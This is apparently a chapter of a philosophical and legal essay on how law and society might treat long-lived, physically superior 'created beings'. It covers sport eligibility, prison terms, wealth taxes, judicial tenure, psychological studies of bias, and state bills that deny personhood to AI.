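A strength test works for hiring because applicants want to score as high as they can. It would work badly for sorting athletes, who could score low on purpose to enter an easier class, so sports bodies prefer to sort people by traits that are harder to fake. Boxers and weightlifters compete in weight classes, for which officials weigh each athlete, and athletes can change their weight. Sex categories sort athletes by group instead of by individual measurement.

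The International Olympic Committee (IOC) explains why it keeps a separate female category in its *Policy on the Protection of the Female (Women's) Category in Olympic Sport* (2026). At the elite level, men have an advantage of 10 to 12 per cent in most running and swimming events and at least 20 per cent in most throwing and jumping events. In lifting, punching and other events that need explosive power, it can exceed 100 per cent. The IOC wants women to have equal opportunities to reach finals and podiums, and wants every sport to have a women's final that can inspire other women and girls. It also cites safety in contact sports. Divisions based on past results, like those in football leagues, wouldn't give women those opportunities, because the fastest women in the world would race in a lower division against men who hadn't qualified for a higher one.

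Until recently, several sports let some athletes with male chromosomes enter women's events if they kept their testosterone below a limit. Since 1 September 2025, World Athletics (2025) has required anyone entering women's events at its world championships and other ranking competitions to take a one-off test for the SRY gene, which normally lies on the Y chromosome and starts male development. It calls the gene "a reliable proxy" for biological sex. In March 2026 the IOC adopted the same test for all women's events at the Olympics, from the Los Angeles Games in July 2028. An athlete who tests negative is eligible for life. One who tests positive may not enter women's events unless she has complete androgen insensitivity syndrome, which prevents the body from responding to testosterone, or another rare condition with a similar effect. A sport that doesn't depend on strength, power or endurance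 may ask for an exemption. The women's tennis tour introduced gene testing in July 2026 (WGAU, *WTA introduces gene testing for all players on women's tennis tour*, 2026).

These rules have many critics. *The IOC's Great Leap Backwards on Genetic Sex Testing* (2026), a commentary on Verfassungsblog, calls the IOC's change "a policy in search of justification". France's bioethics laws forbid most such tests. WFTV's *French sports minister calls gene testing on female athletes 'extreme violence'* reports that the minister, Marina Ferrari, described them in November 2026 as clear discrimination against women. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2025 that Switzerland had not given the South African runner Caster Semenya a fair hearing in her challenge to the earlier testosterone limits, but did not decide whether the limits were lawful.

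The IOC also refuses to consider how large an advantage each athlete has, because it wants the same rule in every sport. The case of Oscar Pistorius shows what judging athletes individually involves. Pistorius, a South African sprinter whose legs had been amputated below the knee, ran on curved carbon-fibre blades. In January 2008 the governing body of athletics banned him from races against runners with natural legs. It relied on tests in Cologne, in which he used about 25 per cent less energy than those runners at the same speed. Four months later the Court of Arbitration for Sport overturned the ban. The tests had covered only running at full speed in a straight line, not the start or acceleration, when the blades might hold him back. The governing body had to prove that the blades gave him an overall advantage, and it had not. The ruling applied only to Pistorius and that model of blade.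 He reached the semi-finals of the 400 metres at the 2012 Olympics.

Individual hearings like this are slow, and experts may still disagree afterward. They make sense when few athletes are involved and the advantage is uncertain. In weightlifting, created beings would clearly have an advantage, so there would be no need for a hearing to establish it.

If sport treated humans as it now treats women, humans would have a protected category, and created beings would compete in an open category that anyone could enter. The human category would give humans a chance of winning and, in boxing or rugby, keep them from being badly hurt. A category only for created beings would protect nobody, because they would win the open events anyway. Excluding them from human events would not imply a lower rank, just as excluding men from women's events does not, as long as the open events had their own prizes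 and publicity. A created being whose muscles had wasted until she was no stronger than a human could reasonably ask for the kind of hearing that Pistorius had.

Extra strength would matter much less in archery, and not at all in chess. But a created archer of 320 might have practised for 300 years, so her age could be a greater advantage than her strength. The IOC's exemption for sports that don't depend on strength, power or endurance would not account for this. Organisers could group competitors by years of experience, which would also help human beginners. In friendly matches they could use handicaps, as golfers do, so that created and human players could compete together.

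### Prison terms

A 25-year sentence takes 31 per cent of an 80-year life but 6 per cent of a 400-year one, so it might mean little to a created being who lives for 400 years. A judge would have to sentence her to 125 years to take the same share of her life. Some countries already adjust fines in this way. Finland sets many fines in proportion to the offender's daily income, because a sum that would ruin a cleaner might mean nothing to a millionaire.

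The analogy with fines is weak, because a prisoner has to live through every year of her sentence, however many years she has left afterwards. A created being's tenth year in a cell would be as long and as lonely as a human's, and a sentence of 125 years would put her through five times as many such years as a human would serve for the same crime. Measuring lives by shares gives strange results here, as it did in choosing whom to rescue. A 20-year-old human has about three times as many years left as a 60-year-old, but few people would want the younger one to serve three times as long for the same burglary.

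Prison also deprives people of what they would have done outside, and this loss differs between the two groups. A woman who goes in at 30 and comes out at 55 has probably lost her chance to have children, along with most of her career. A created being released at 55 would have 345 years left to start again. The same sentence therefore harms the human more, but this seems a better argument for shortening the human's sentence than for adding a century to the created being's.

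Prison sentences also keep dangerous people away from others. Humans commit fewer violent crimes as they age, so a violent man of 30 is usually much less dangerous by 55. A created being might be as fit and dangerous at 55 as she was at 30, but a parole board can judge her by how she has behaved.

A life sentence lasts much longer for a created being than for a human. For someone convicted at 30, it means 370 years rather than 50. The U.S. Supreme Court observed in *Graham v. Florida* (2010) that a boy of 16 and a man of 75 who both receive life without parole get the same punishment in name only. The European Court of Human Rights held in *Vinter v. United Kingdom* (2013) that prisoners serving life must have some prospect of release, and noted wide international support for a review after no more than 25 years. If reviews were held every 25 years, a created being sentenced at 30 would have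 14 in her lifetime. A human sentenced at 30 would have one at 55 and, if still alive, another at 80. The same rule would apply to both groups, but it would give more opportunities for release to whoever has longer to serve.

### Savings and public office

A government worried about how much wealth created beings could build up over the centuries could cap their wealth or tax everyone's by the same rule. The table shows what one unit saved at 20 would be worth at the end of each saver's life, if it grew at 2 per cent a year above inflation before tax.

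| Tax | Human, aged 80 | Created being, aged 400 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.3 | 1,850 |
| 40% at death | 2.0 | 1,110 |
| 1% of wealth each year | 1.8 | 41 |
| 2% of wealth each year | 0.98 | 0.86 |

A tax at death applies the same rule to everyone but strongly favours people who live much longer. Suppose a human family keeps the same unit invested for 380 years, and the government takes 40 per cent of the investment every 30 years, when it passes from parent to child. The family would end up with about 4 units. A created being would pay the tax only once over the same period and leave about 1,110.

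Lawmakers have already dealt with owners that don't die, such as churches, companies and trusts. English kings collected payments when a landowner died and his heir took over, so they lost money whenever land passed to a monastery. In 1279 Edward I restricted such transfers. Britain now taxes many trusts at up to 6 per cent of their value every ten years, and Canada taxes most trusts every 21 years as if they had sold everything they owned. A government could apply either method to people, for example by collecting inheritance tax every 30 years from anyone still alive.

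An annual wealth tax is simpler, but it also hurts ordinary savers. A 1 per cent tax leaves the human in the table with 45 per cent less at age 80. An exemption for modest savings would protect her and a young created being equally well, and the created being would start to pay only when her wealth passed the exempt amount. The tax would also apply to human dynasties, unlike a limit on the property of created beings.

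Public office raises the same problem. Suppose a supreme court has nine judges, each appointed for life at the age of 50. If all of them are human and live to 80, a seat opens about every three years and four months. If all of them are created beings, a seat opens about every 39 years, and most voters would see only one or two new judges in their lifetimes. Barring created beings from the court would prevent this, but it would exclude good judges for a trait unrelated to judging. Limiting every judge, human or created, to a single 18-year term would produce a vacancy every two years.

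Some existing age limits would fit the created beings badly. Many countries make judges retire at 70 or 75, mainly because human minds and bodies tend to decline around then. Old age looks like a condition status, since anyone may reach it, but a created being of 75 would have none of the decline that justifies the rule and would be excluded for another 325 years. The age limit would be a proxy rule that was wrong about almost all of them. Countries could instead use fixed terms to bring in new judges, and medical checks to remove any judge, human or created, who was no longer fit to serve.

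Lawmakers could also abuse neutral wording. For example, a law against owning the same house for more than 100 years would never make a human move. One way to detect such a law is to ask whether it would ever restrict anyone if everyone were human. An 18-year term limit for judges would pass this test, since many human judges have wanted to stay longer.

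## How do people treat those they believe to be physically superior?

Aristotle thought a strong body could be a sign that someone was born to serve. In the *Politics*, he says that nature tends to give slaves bodies strong enough for heavy labour, and free men upright bodies that are useless for such work but suited to public life. He admits that the opposite often happens, and he treats the body as only a clue, because a natural slave is someone unable to deliberate. Yet in the same passage he says that if some men's bodies surpassed everyone else's as much as the statues of the gods do, all would agree that the others should be their slaves. His readers might therefore think a created being was born to serve if they noticed her strength for labour, or to rule if they noticed her godlike appearance.

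Later writers used supposed toughness to excuse harsh treatment. Thomas Jefferson wrote in *Notes on the State of Virginia* (1785) that Black people seemed to need less sleep than white people and that their griefs were "transient". In the 1840s the American surgeon James Marion Sims experimented on enslaved women without anaesthesia. *Students’ perceptions on race in medical education and healthcare* attributes this to a false belief that Black people felt less pain. That may not be the whole explanation, since ether came into general use only after 1846, partway through his experiments. But the belief suited slave-owners because it made overwork and rough surgery look less cruel.

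Experiments can show how people tend to treat a group once they think of it as physically superior, and so how risky it would be to encourage them to think that way. But popular attitudes don't determine who matters morally. Slavery was wrong in Athens even though most free Athenians accepted it, and what humans owe the created beings would not change even if every human in a survey ranked them last.

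### Strength and pain

In *A Superhumanization Bias in Whites' Perceptions of Blacks*, Waytz, Hoffman and Trawalter (2015) tested whether white Americans attribute superhuman qualities to Black people, and whether those who do also think Black people feel less pain.

Their first three experiments, with 30, 27 and 34 participants, measured how quickly people sorted words. In the first, participants were faster when Black faces shared a key with words like "wizard" and white faces shared one with words like "citizen" than when the pairings were reversed. The effect was very large (1.61 standard deviations), but the sample was tiny. In the other two, participants sorted superhuman words faster than human ones after glimpsing a Black face, but not after glimpsing a white one. Most of the superhuman words were about magic and ghosts, so these results reveal little about attitudes to strong bodies.

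The two online experiments are more relevant. In the first, 94 people looked at pairs of photographs and chose whether the Black or the white person was more likely to have an impossible ability, such as lifting a tank. They chose the Black person 3.8 times out of six on average, against an unbiased three (d = 0.73). In the second, 190 people compared John, who was Black, with Jeff, who was white. On average, they gave John 1.9 of three superhuman abilities, against an unbiased 1.5 (d = 0.52). They then imagined both men suffering the same seven injuries, such as a burn or a dislocated shoulder, and chose John as the one who would need more pain medication only 2.1 times on average, against an unbiased 3.5 (d = 0.66). The more superhuman abilities participants gave John, the less often they thought he would need more medication (r = −0.27).

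Waytz and colleagues explain this by moral typecasting, the tendency to see others either as agents who act or as victims who suffer. On this account, someone who seems extremely capable also seems less able to suffer. The explanation is plausible, but a correlation of −0.27 accounts for only about 7 per cent of the variation in the pain scores, and general prejudice could have produced both answers. Participants also had to choose one of the two men every time, so they could not say that both would need the same dose.

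*Racial Bias in Perceptions of Others' Pain* (Trawalter, Hoffman and Waytz, 2012), an earlier paper by the same team, suggests a different cause. It found that injury reports in American football rated injured Black players as more likely to play in the next game than injured white players. In experiments, Black and white Americans, including nurses, assumed that Black people feel less pain. Two further experiments traced this assumption to perceived status and hardship rather than race itself.

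The two explanations lead to different predictions about created beings. If people think the capable suffer less, they will underestimate the pain of all created beings. If they think hardship toughens people, they will underestimate the pain of a created dockworker, but perhaps not the pain of one who has been rich for 200 years.

Kelly Hoffman and colleagues (2016) studied beliefs about bodies more directly, first among white members of the public and then among 222 white medical students and residents. *Misunderstanding of race as biology has deep negative biological and social consequences* (Lujan and DiCarlo, 2024) reports that 40 per cent of the first- and second-year students believed that Black people have thicker skin. About half of the medical group held false beliefs of this kind, according to *Treatment Disparities Among the Black Population*. Those who did gave Black patients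 lower pain ratings and worse treatment recommendations than white patients, while the others rated Black patients' pain higher and showed no bias in their recommendations.

The study didn't assign these beliefs at random, so it can't prove that they caused the worse treatment. But it does suggest a danger for created beings. Their doctors would correctly believe that a created being is three times as strong as a human, and could easily infer from this that her broken arm hurts less, though by stipulation it hurts just as much. She might even need a larger dose of painkiller if she has more muscle.

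Asking a patient how much pain she is in doesn't always ensure that doctors treat it. *The neurobiology of social stress resulting from Racism* cites a study of emergency patients with broken limbs, in which Black patients were less likely than white patients to receive painkillers although they reported similar pain. The belief that Black people have tougher bodies may be only part of the reason, since doctors can also distrust what patients tell them.

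### Threat and dehumanisation

People may also feel threatened by those who outperform them. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a four-minute video about robots. Half saw an interview with an android built to look like its engineer, and half saw one with NAO, which has a human shape but is plainly a machine. Some heard that the new robots could outperform humans at weightlifting, tennis, chess and problem-solving, and others heard only that the robots could do these things. Participants then rated how much robots in general threatened human jobs and safety, and how much they threatened human identity. The table gives the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7.

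| Robot in the video | Threat to jobs and safety | Threat to identity |
|---|---|---|
| Android that outperforms humans | 4.88 | 4.56 |
| Android, no comparison with humans | 4.33 | 3.87 |
| NAO that outperforms humans | 4.25 | 3.65 |
| NAO, no comparison with humans | 4.49 | 3.74 |

Superior ability made robots seem more threatening only when they looked human. Among people told that the robots outperform humans, those who saw the android gave threat ratings at least half a standard deviation higher than those who saw NAO, a less humanlike robot. Those who saw the android were also less willing to support robotics research.

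Created beings would both look human and outperform humans, which is worrying. But the video showed robots that were mentally as well as physically superior, so the threat may have come from the chess as much as the weightlifting. The researchers also didn't ask whether it would be wrong to harm the robots, and people can feel threatened by someone without wishing her harm. In a doctoral dissertation, Grundke reports that people felt their status was threatened when they worked with a machine that did the job better than humans, both in a laboratory study of 104 people and in an online study of 589. Contrary to expectations, those who felt more threatened were also more willing to interact with the machine. A removal man might likewise feel diminished by a created colleague and still be glad of her help carrying a piano.

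People may also see enhanced people as less than human. Castelo, Schmitt and Sarvary found in *Human or Robot?* (2019) that participants likened people who used products to raise their mental abilities above normal to robots, and thought them less capable of emotion. Participants didn't react this way to people who used the same products to restore lost abilities, so they seem to have objected to exceeding the normal range, not to the technology. The effect also disappeared when the user's aim was to help others.

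These enhancements were mental, and the users had chosen them. People might react less harshly to created beings, who have ordinary human minds and never chose their bodies. *Served by a Cyborg* (Hess, Mende and colleagues, 2024) is more relevant to physical strength because it studies how customers respond to staff who use devices such as exoskeletons. But it measures satisfaction and loyalty, and customers can be satisfied with a worker without caring about the worker's welfare.

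Dehumanisation may spread to ordinary humans as well. Kim and McGill (2024), in *AI-induced dehumanization*, found that humanlike machines can lead people to see other humans as less human and to treat them worse. The effect weakened when the machines had abilities that no human could have. A 400-year life might weaken it too, but triple strength might not, since a human champion can lift more than an average created being.

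### What attracts moral concern

Most of these experiments measured things such as threat or estimates of pain, rather than moral concern. In *Which Artificial Intelligences Do People Care About Most?*, Ladak, Harris and Anthis (2024) asked about moral concern directly. They showed 1,163 Americans 13 pairs of imaginary artificial beings each, and asked which being in each pair it would be more wrong to harm. The descriptions each participant saw varied at random on seven of 11 features.

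Participants were 16 percentage points more likely to choose a being with a humanlike body than one with no body, and 7 points more likely to choose one with a robot-like body. The largest effects came from acting on moral judgments (24 points) and expressing emotions (22 points), each compared with not doing so at all. Cooperating with humans added 18 points.

The created beings should do well by these standards, because they look human and have human emotions and consciences. But Ladak and colleagues suspect that people see artificial beings as threatening, and so give the most concern only to those that seem well disposed towards humans. Castelo and colleagues' finding about helpful motives fits this. A rude and unhelpful created being might then lose concern that a similar human would keep. The created beings vary in kindness as much as humans do, so many of them would fail such a test.

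A being's purpose also affected participants' choices. They were 10 points less likely to choose a being that worked for a business, and 12 points less likely to choose one that provided entertainment, than one that provided companionship. If companies created beings to do heavy work, people might therefore care less about harming them, although the reason someone was made doesn't affect how much she suffers.

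The 11 features did not include strength or lifespan. The experiment also compared artificial beings only with one another, so a being could rank above all the others and still rank below any human.

### Favouring humans when minds are equal

Shelly Kagan doubted that many people are speciesists. Caviola, Schubert and colleagues tested this in *Humans first* (2022), which reports six studies of Americans, with 1,919 participants after exclusions. In one study of 253 people, 70 per cent would save a human before a chimpanzee with equal mental capacities, and 27 per cent thought it equally right to save either. Even when the chimpanzee had the greater capacities, 53 per cent chose the human.

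In the study closest to our case, 214 participants considered two imaginary alien species, Atlans and Bredlans, with minds as advanced as human ones. The participants said whom a rescuer should help if he could help only one.

| Rescuer and choice | Help the first | Flip a coin | Help the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human choosing between a human and an Atlan | 56% | 43% | 1% |
| Atlan choosing between a human and an Atlan | 14% | 46% | 40% |
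| Atlan choosing between a human and a Bredlan | 18% | 72% | 10% |
| Human choosing between an Atlan and a Bredlan | 3% | 95% | 2% |

Most of this looks like loyalty, not a belief that humans rank higher. If participants had thought that humans outrank Atlans, they should have told the Atlan rescuer to help the human too, but only 14 per cent did. When an Atlan had to choose between a human and a Bredlan, with no tie to either, like McMahan's Martian lifeguard, nearly three quarters of participants wanted a coin toss. Participants still showed some bias, since more of them told humans to favour their own kind than told Atlans to. The 56 per cent also includes people who leaned only slightly towards the human, and the coin toss was the most common single answer on the seven-point scale.

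Favouring humans in a rescue is much milder than harming someone else for their benefit. In another of the studies, with 249 participants, 63 per cent of those asked about helping would put a human before an Atlan, while 35 per cent of those asked about harming would actively harm an Atlan to help a human. Even a minority of that size would be frightening for created beings living among humans. The Atlans in this study usually had simpler minds than humans, but each participant also judged a case in which both had advanced minds, and the answers were similar.

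The same studies provide good evidence that a category can matter in itself. Among 559 participants, 85 per cent of those asked about monkeys put humans first, compared with 60 per cent of those asked about aliens whose typical members had equally simple minds. In the study that included harm, people also gave monkeys less protection than Atlans, though they rated the two kinds of mind about equally. Caviola and colleagues suggest a specific bias against anything people classify as an animal. The gap of 25 percentage points is large, although the comparison is imperfect because people associate more with the word "monkey" than a level of intelligence.

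Created beings might escape much of this bias because they look human. But in *Robot Or Human?*, Bernd Schmitt, one of the researchers on the enhancement study, describes an "anti-robot speciesism", a tendency to treat robots as fundamentally different even when they are indistinguishable from humans. If people react this way to artificial origins in general, created beings might avoid the bias among strangers but face it as soon as anyone saw their identity papers.

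Children seem to give species less weight than adults do. *Becoming Speciesist* (2025) reports on 122 people in the United States and 185 in Spain, who imagined two sinking boats and could save only one. Answers were scored from −1 for saving the human to 1 for saving the monkey. When the two were equally clever, the average was −0.62 for American adults and −0.14 for American children aged 6 to 10. In Spain, the averages were −0.60 and −0.18. When the monkey was cleverer than any human, children in both countries tended to save the monkey, while adults still slightly favoured saving the human. The adult results support the earlier finding in a second country. The study compared different people at one time, so it can't show that any child's attitude changes with age. But it gives some reason to hope that children who grew up alongside created beings would find it natural to treat them as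 equals.

None of these experiments varied lifespan, which *Becoming Speciesist* lists among the factors that might affect moral judgments. Researchers could easily test its effect by telling half the participants that the Atlan will live to 80 and the other half that it will live to 400, then seeing whether the longer life makes them more willing to save it. They could then describe the same two patients with equally painful burns and only one dose of painkiller. If the longer life made participants less willing to give the Atlan the painkiller, the years it stood to lose could hardly explain their choice.

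## Should the law have one category for both groups or two?

The law could treat created beings as people like any others, with the same rules for voting, pensions and everything else. It could give them equal status but some different entitlements, such as a later pension. Or it could create a second legal status for them, with its own rights and duties and perhaps its own government.

### Would existing law already cover them?

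If legislators did nothing, judges would have to decide which laws protected these beings. *Legally Human?* (Lawrence and Brazier, 2018) examines how English law might treat "novel beings", including enhanced humans and organisms designed from scratch. The European Convention on Human Rights gives "everyone" a right to life without defining the word, though according to an official guide it means only humans. The English law of murder protects any "reasonable creature in being". The phrase comes from the judge Edward Coke, who applied it to men, women and children of any religion, including foreigners and outlaws. Lawyers have traditionally taken "reasonable" here to mean human.

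Lawrence and Brazier imagine two distant descendants of Lawrence. Zara's ancestors all reproduced in the usual way, while biotechnology gave Ava her enhanced abilities. Both have greater physical and mental powers than he does, and Lawrence and Brazier think it would be nonsense to call Zara human but not Ava. A being grown from an edited human embryo is in Ava's position. She would have a right to life and liberty from birth, and the old law of trespass to the person would protect her from assault and imprisonment.

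A created being assembled from chemicals would have a weaker case, because she would have no human ancestors. Earlier lawyers also denied protection to "monsters", creatures born to a woman but without human shape. As late as 1957, the legal scholar Glanville Williams thought it lawful to kill such a creature mercifully. The Court of Appeal refused to apply the category to a severely impaired conjoined twin, though one judge left open whether it might apply in a more extreme case. It would hardly apply to a healthy baby with a human face.

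Lawrence and Brazier would prefer judges to ask whether a being can reason. In 2014 a New York court refused to free a chimpanzee called Tommy, ruling that chimpanzees can't bear legal duties. A created adult can bear them, so the court's reasoning would support her claim to be a person. But no newborn, human or created, can bear duties, so the ability to bear them can't be the only test of who is a person.

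Losing the argument would be disastrous for her. As Lawrence and Brazier point out, a being that the law doesn't count as human presumably couldn't own anything, and humans might own it. It couldn't be tried for theft, but it could be destroyed as a dangerous animal. Patent holders might also control such beings, a risk Aisling McMahon examines in work that Lawrence and Morley mention in *Novel Beings*. American law forbids patents on a "human organism", but that would protect a created being only if she counted as one.

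Legislators could remove the doubt with one sentence saying that "person", "human being" and "everyone" include created beings. The sentence should also say that it covers voting, property and public office, because a general definition has failed before. In 1850 Parliament declared that masculine words in statutes included women unless the statute said otherwise. Yet in *Chorlton v Lings* (1868) the court turned away thousands of women in Manchester who had tried to register as voters under an act that gave the vote to "every man" who met certain conditions. The law would mention created beings as a group only to include them, and most officials would never need to know who was created.

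### Laws that reserve personhood for humans

Some American states have moved in the opposite direction. Since 2022, legislators in 12 states have introduced bills to deny AI systems legal personhood (the capacity to have legal rights and duties) or to declare that they aren't conscious. Idaho, North Dakota, Utah and Tennessee had enacted such bans by September 2026, according to AI Frontiers' *It's Too Early to Ban AI Personhood* (2026). Oklahoma's House passed a bill by 94 votes to 2 in March 2026, and Ohio's was still active that June, according to Ungovr.

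The early bills were mainly about nature. At hearings in Idaho, the sponsor talked about a tree that owns itself, an orangutan with legal personhood and a robot brothel. The Regulatory Review's *Legislating AI Consciousness Without an Exit* (2026) describes a Washington bill that followed a local vote to give a river legal rights. The bill would deny personhood to AI, atmospheric gases, astronomical objects and the weather.

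Some of these laws could exclude the created beings even though they are not AI systems. Utah Code's *Legal personhood restricted* (2024) forbids courts and other public bodies from recognising personhood in 11 categories, including nonhuman animals and "any other member of a taxonomic domain that is not a human being". Every organism belongs to a domain, the broadest grouping in biology, so the phrase covers every living thing except humans. The chapter's definitions, reproduced by Counsel Stack (2026), limit "human being" to members of *Homo sapiens*.

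In Utah, then, a created being's rights would depend on which definition of a species the judge preferred. A being grown from an edited embryo would probably count as *Homo sapiens*, but one assembled from chemicals might not. If an employer refused to pay the being assembled from chemicals, the court might be unable to hear her claim, although it would hear the same claim from a colleague with the same mind and strength. Bills in Washington, South Carolina and Missouri copy Utah's list and definitions almost word for word, so they would cause the same problem.

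Tennessee came close to doing the same. Legilist's *Senate Bill 837* (2025) records that the first draft defined a natural person as a living member of *Homo sapiens*. In April 2026 the state senate replaced this with a statement that "person" does not include artificial intelligence, algorithms, software, computer hardware or "any type of machine". A created being is none of these. A court would have to stretch the ordinary meaning of "machine" a long way to include a being that eats and gets sick, although synthetic biologists sometimes call the things they build "biological machines".

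The Ohio General Assembly's *H. B. No. 469* is vaguer. Its definition of AI begins with "any software, machine, or system capable of simulating humanlike cognitive functions". An opponent of the created beings could argue that an assembled brain is such a system. The obvious reply is that a created being actually thinks rather than simulating thought. If she lost that argument, she couldn't marry, own property, run a company or be liable for harm under the bill (Strohacker, 2025, *H.B. 469 Bill Analysis*).

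According to *Can AI be conscious in Ohio*, the bills' supporters are mainly motivated by religious belief and by concerns about human accountability and child safety. None of these is a strong reason to exclude created beings. Ohio's sponsor, Thaddeus Claggett, appeals to the belief that only humans bear God's image, and says that a donkey able to speak would still not be human. Someone who agrees might exclude a being assembled from chemicals, but could hardly exclude one who grew from a human embryo. Supporters who care about accountability say that companies shouldn't be able to blame their software for accidents. That is a sensible worry, but the law already deals with it for human workers. If a delivery driver injures someone at work, his employer usually has to pay, without anyone having to deny that the driver is a person. As for child safety, a child may form an unhealthy attachment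 to a chatbot, but a created classmate could be as real a friend as a human one.

None of the bills that The Regulatory Review examined has an expiry date or requires a scientific review. The Review suggests that such laws should lapse after ten years unless legislators renew them. Expiry would help created beings in Utah, but the state could do better now by limiting its ban to the things its legislators had in mind, as Tennessee did.

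### Does a person have to be mortal?

Isaac Asimov's story "The Bicentennial Man" (1976) is about a robot who wants the law to recognise him as human. Andrew Martin starts out as a household servant, earns money by carving wood and buys his freedom. He later exchanges his metal body for one that looks and works much like a human's. He also designs artificial organs, which humans begin to use, so their bodies become more like his. The legislature still won't declare him human, and he concludes that the obstacle is his undying brain, because people can tolerate an immortal robot but not an immortal human. He has a surgeon alter his brain so that it will fail within about a year. He is declared human on his two-hundredth birthday, shortly before he dies.

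The story is politically believable, since people who envied the created beings' 400-year lifespans might well demand some sacrifice before accepting them as equals. But Andrew's operation makes him no kinder, cleverer or more responsible, so if he deserves recognition after it, he deserved it before.

Created beings would pass a test that required only mortality, since they all die. A stricter test might require them to die at about the age humans do, so each would have to give up 320 years of life to qualify. This test would also have absurd results for humans. If a new medicine let a 79-year-old woman live to 400, she would stop being a legal person when she took it, and her children could presumably inherit her house.

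A better reason for caring about mortality is that death frees up jobs, land and political power for younger people. But fixed terms of office and taxes on old fortunes can also do that.

### Equal persons with different claims

Two groups can share a legal category without having identical entitlements. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar consider how a liberal society should respond if AI systems became persons in Rawls's sense. Two of their four options, Revise and Reject, would change the account of personhood to exclude AI systems that feel nothing, so they don't apply to created beings, who do feel. The other two accept artificial persons. Extend would give them the rights and duties humans have, with small adjustments where necessary. Rethink would treat them as equals but reconsider from the start what they and humans owe each other.

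Howells-Whitaker and Lazar prefer Rethink. To explain how equals can have different claims, they use the philosopher G. A. Cohen's argument that any principle that depends on facts rests on a deeper one that doesn't. For example, a rule that people may retire at 65 might rest on the principle that nobody should have to work when old age makes it too hard. If some people are still vigorous at 300, the same principle supports a later retirement age for them, which changes their claims but not how much they count.

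The table compares their reasons for thinking that artificial persons would have different claims with the facts about created beings.

| Feature | Artificial persons | Created beings |
|---|---|---|
| Number | Can copy themselves and merge again | One mind in one body |
| Survival | Can last indefinitely and restart from a saved copy | Die by 400, with no copy |
| Coercion | Have no body to seize, but others can harm or destroy them in other ways | Can be arrested, jailed or injured |
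| Needs | Computing power and energy | Food, housing and medicine |
| Outlook | May have no inner life, or one humans can't imagine | Human, with up to 400 years of memories |

Copying causes the most trouble. An artificial person could make a thousand copies of itself before an election and merge with them afterwards. If every copy had a vote, one person could outvote a village, but making the copies share one vote might wrong them. Created beings don't raise this problem, because each would have only one vote at a time. Each would vote in more elections than a human over its lifetime, about 95 against 15 if both voted every four years from the age of 18. But nobody thinks it unfair that a 78-year-old human has voted more often than her grandson.

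Enforcing the law against stronger beings raises only practical questions. Police officers already arrest people much stronger than themselves by bringing colleagues or a weapon. Arresting a created being might take three officers and stronger handcuffs, but she would fear prison as a human does, so the ordinary criminal law could deter her.

Of the reasons Howells-Whitaker and Lazar give for Rethink, only indefinite survival has a real counterpart in created beings, because 400 years is long enough to upset rules designed for shorter lives. Most of these rules can be rewritten for everyone, for example by basing pensions on whether a person can still work. A few might still have to mention the group. An insurer may need different tables to price annuities, and weightlifting may need a human category. Extend allows small adjustments like these, so the reasons for Rethink hardly apply to created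 beings.

McKeown, in *What do we owe to Novel Synthetic Beings*, reaches a similar view of equality from a different starting point. He thinks a being has moral status because of its mind, but that we must also consider its body to work out what we owe it, since the body shapes what it can do and want. He discusses Samantha, the operating system in the film *Her* (2013), who has no body of her own and is in love with hundreds of people at once. Marriage law would have to be thoroughly rewritten to suit Samantha, whereas a created being could marry under the present law.

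### The case for two statuses

Even so, humans might want a separate status for their own protection. With equal numbers of births, created voters would eventually outnumber human ones by about six to one and could win every election in which the groups disagreed. They might never act unjustly, but humans would have to rely on their restraint. A separate status could guarantee humans some land, public offices and control over their own schools, whatever the majority wanted.

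Two statuses could also let each group govern itself. Created beings might want planning laws that cover the next 300 years, while humans might reasonably object to paying for a sea wall that won't be needed in their lifetimes. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether humans and artificial persons should share one constitution or live as two peoples under something like international law.

Finally, a clear boundary might prevent disputes. Fox News' *Ohio lawmaker proposes comprehensive ban on marrying AI systems* quotes Claggett as wanting "no question regarding the legal status of AI". Supporters of two categories could argue for the same certainty about created beings, and add that everyone would know from birth which rules applied to them.

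The worry about elections is serious, but the law can address it without creating two statuses. New Zealand has reserved seats in parliament for Māori since 1867, and voters of Māori descent can choose whether to vote for these seats or the general ones. Māori and other New Zealanders are equal citizens under the same criminal law. Seats reserved for humans could work the same way, and a constitution could protect basic rights from any simple majority. Both groups would then have one status with different entitlements. The reserved seats would treat people differently according to their kind, so humans should have to show that they need them, and give them up if they don't.

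Self-government works best when people can choose which institutions to use. In Brussels, separate French-speaking and Dutch-speaking authorities run schools, and parents can choose between them. Howells-Whitaker and Lazar ask whether a human could opt into the constitution for artificial persons, and whether an artificial person could opt into the human one. If so, membership would resemble citizenship of a country they had moved to; otherwise, it would be fixed for life by what sort of being they were. Either way, the two groups would need a common court for cases between them, such as when an artificial person driving a car ran over a human cyclist.

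Two categories would also be hard to apply, because the groups might have children together. Suppose the daughter of a human and a created being can expect to live to 240 and is twice as strong as a human. She doesn't obviously belong in either category. Her parents would live under different laws, and officials would need a rule for deciding which laws applied to her. Apartheid South Africa assigned everyone a race and spent decades dealing with people who were hard to classify. In the 1960s its officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a schoolgirl with two white parents, as Coloured because of how she looked, and her school expelled her.

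Even recording which group a person belongs to could be dangerous. Before the Second World War, Dutch population registers listed people's religion for ordinary administrative reasons, and the German occupiers later used them to find Jews. Doctors would need to know that a patient was a created being, and insurers might too, but this wouldn't justify printing it on every identity card.

### Separate but equal

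Someone could answer that two statuses need not be unequal if each group gets rights and services of the same value. The United States tried this with race. In *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), the Supreme Court upheld a Louisiana law that required railways to provide "equal but separate" carriages for white and Black passengers. The majority said that if Black people took the law as a mark of inferiority, it was only because they chose to. Justice Harlan replied in dissent that everyone knew the law's purpose was to keep Black passengers away from white ones.

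In *Brown v. Board of Education* (1954), the US Supreme Court rejected "separate but equal" for public schools. It accepted that the Black and white schools in these cases were equal, or becoming so, in things like buildings, courses and teachers' pay. But it held that separate schools were still unequal, because segregation made Black children feel they had a lower status in the community.

The philosopher Deborah Hellman develops this thought in *When Is Discrimination Wrong?* (2008). If a head teacher seats pupils in alphabetical order, half on each side of the hall, nobody has a complaint. If she puts Black pupils on the left and white pupils on the right, she wrongs the Black pupils, though the seats are equally good. On Hellman's view, a classification is wrong when it demeans people, which means treating them as having lower moral worth while holding some power over them. Whether it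 demeans them depends on a society's history and customs, not on what the head teacher intended or whether a particular pupil felt hurt.

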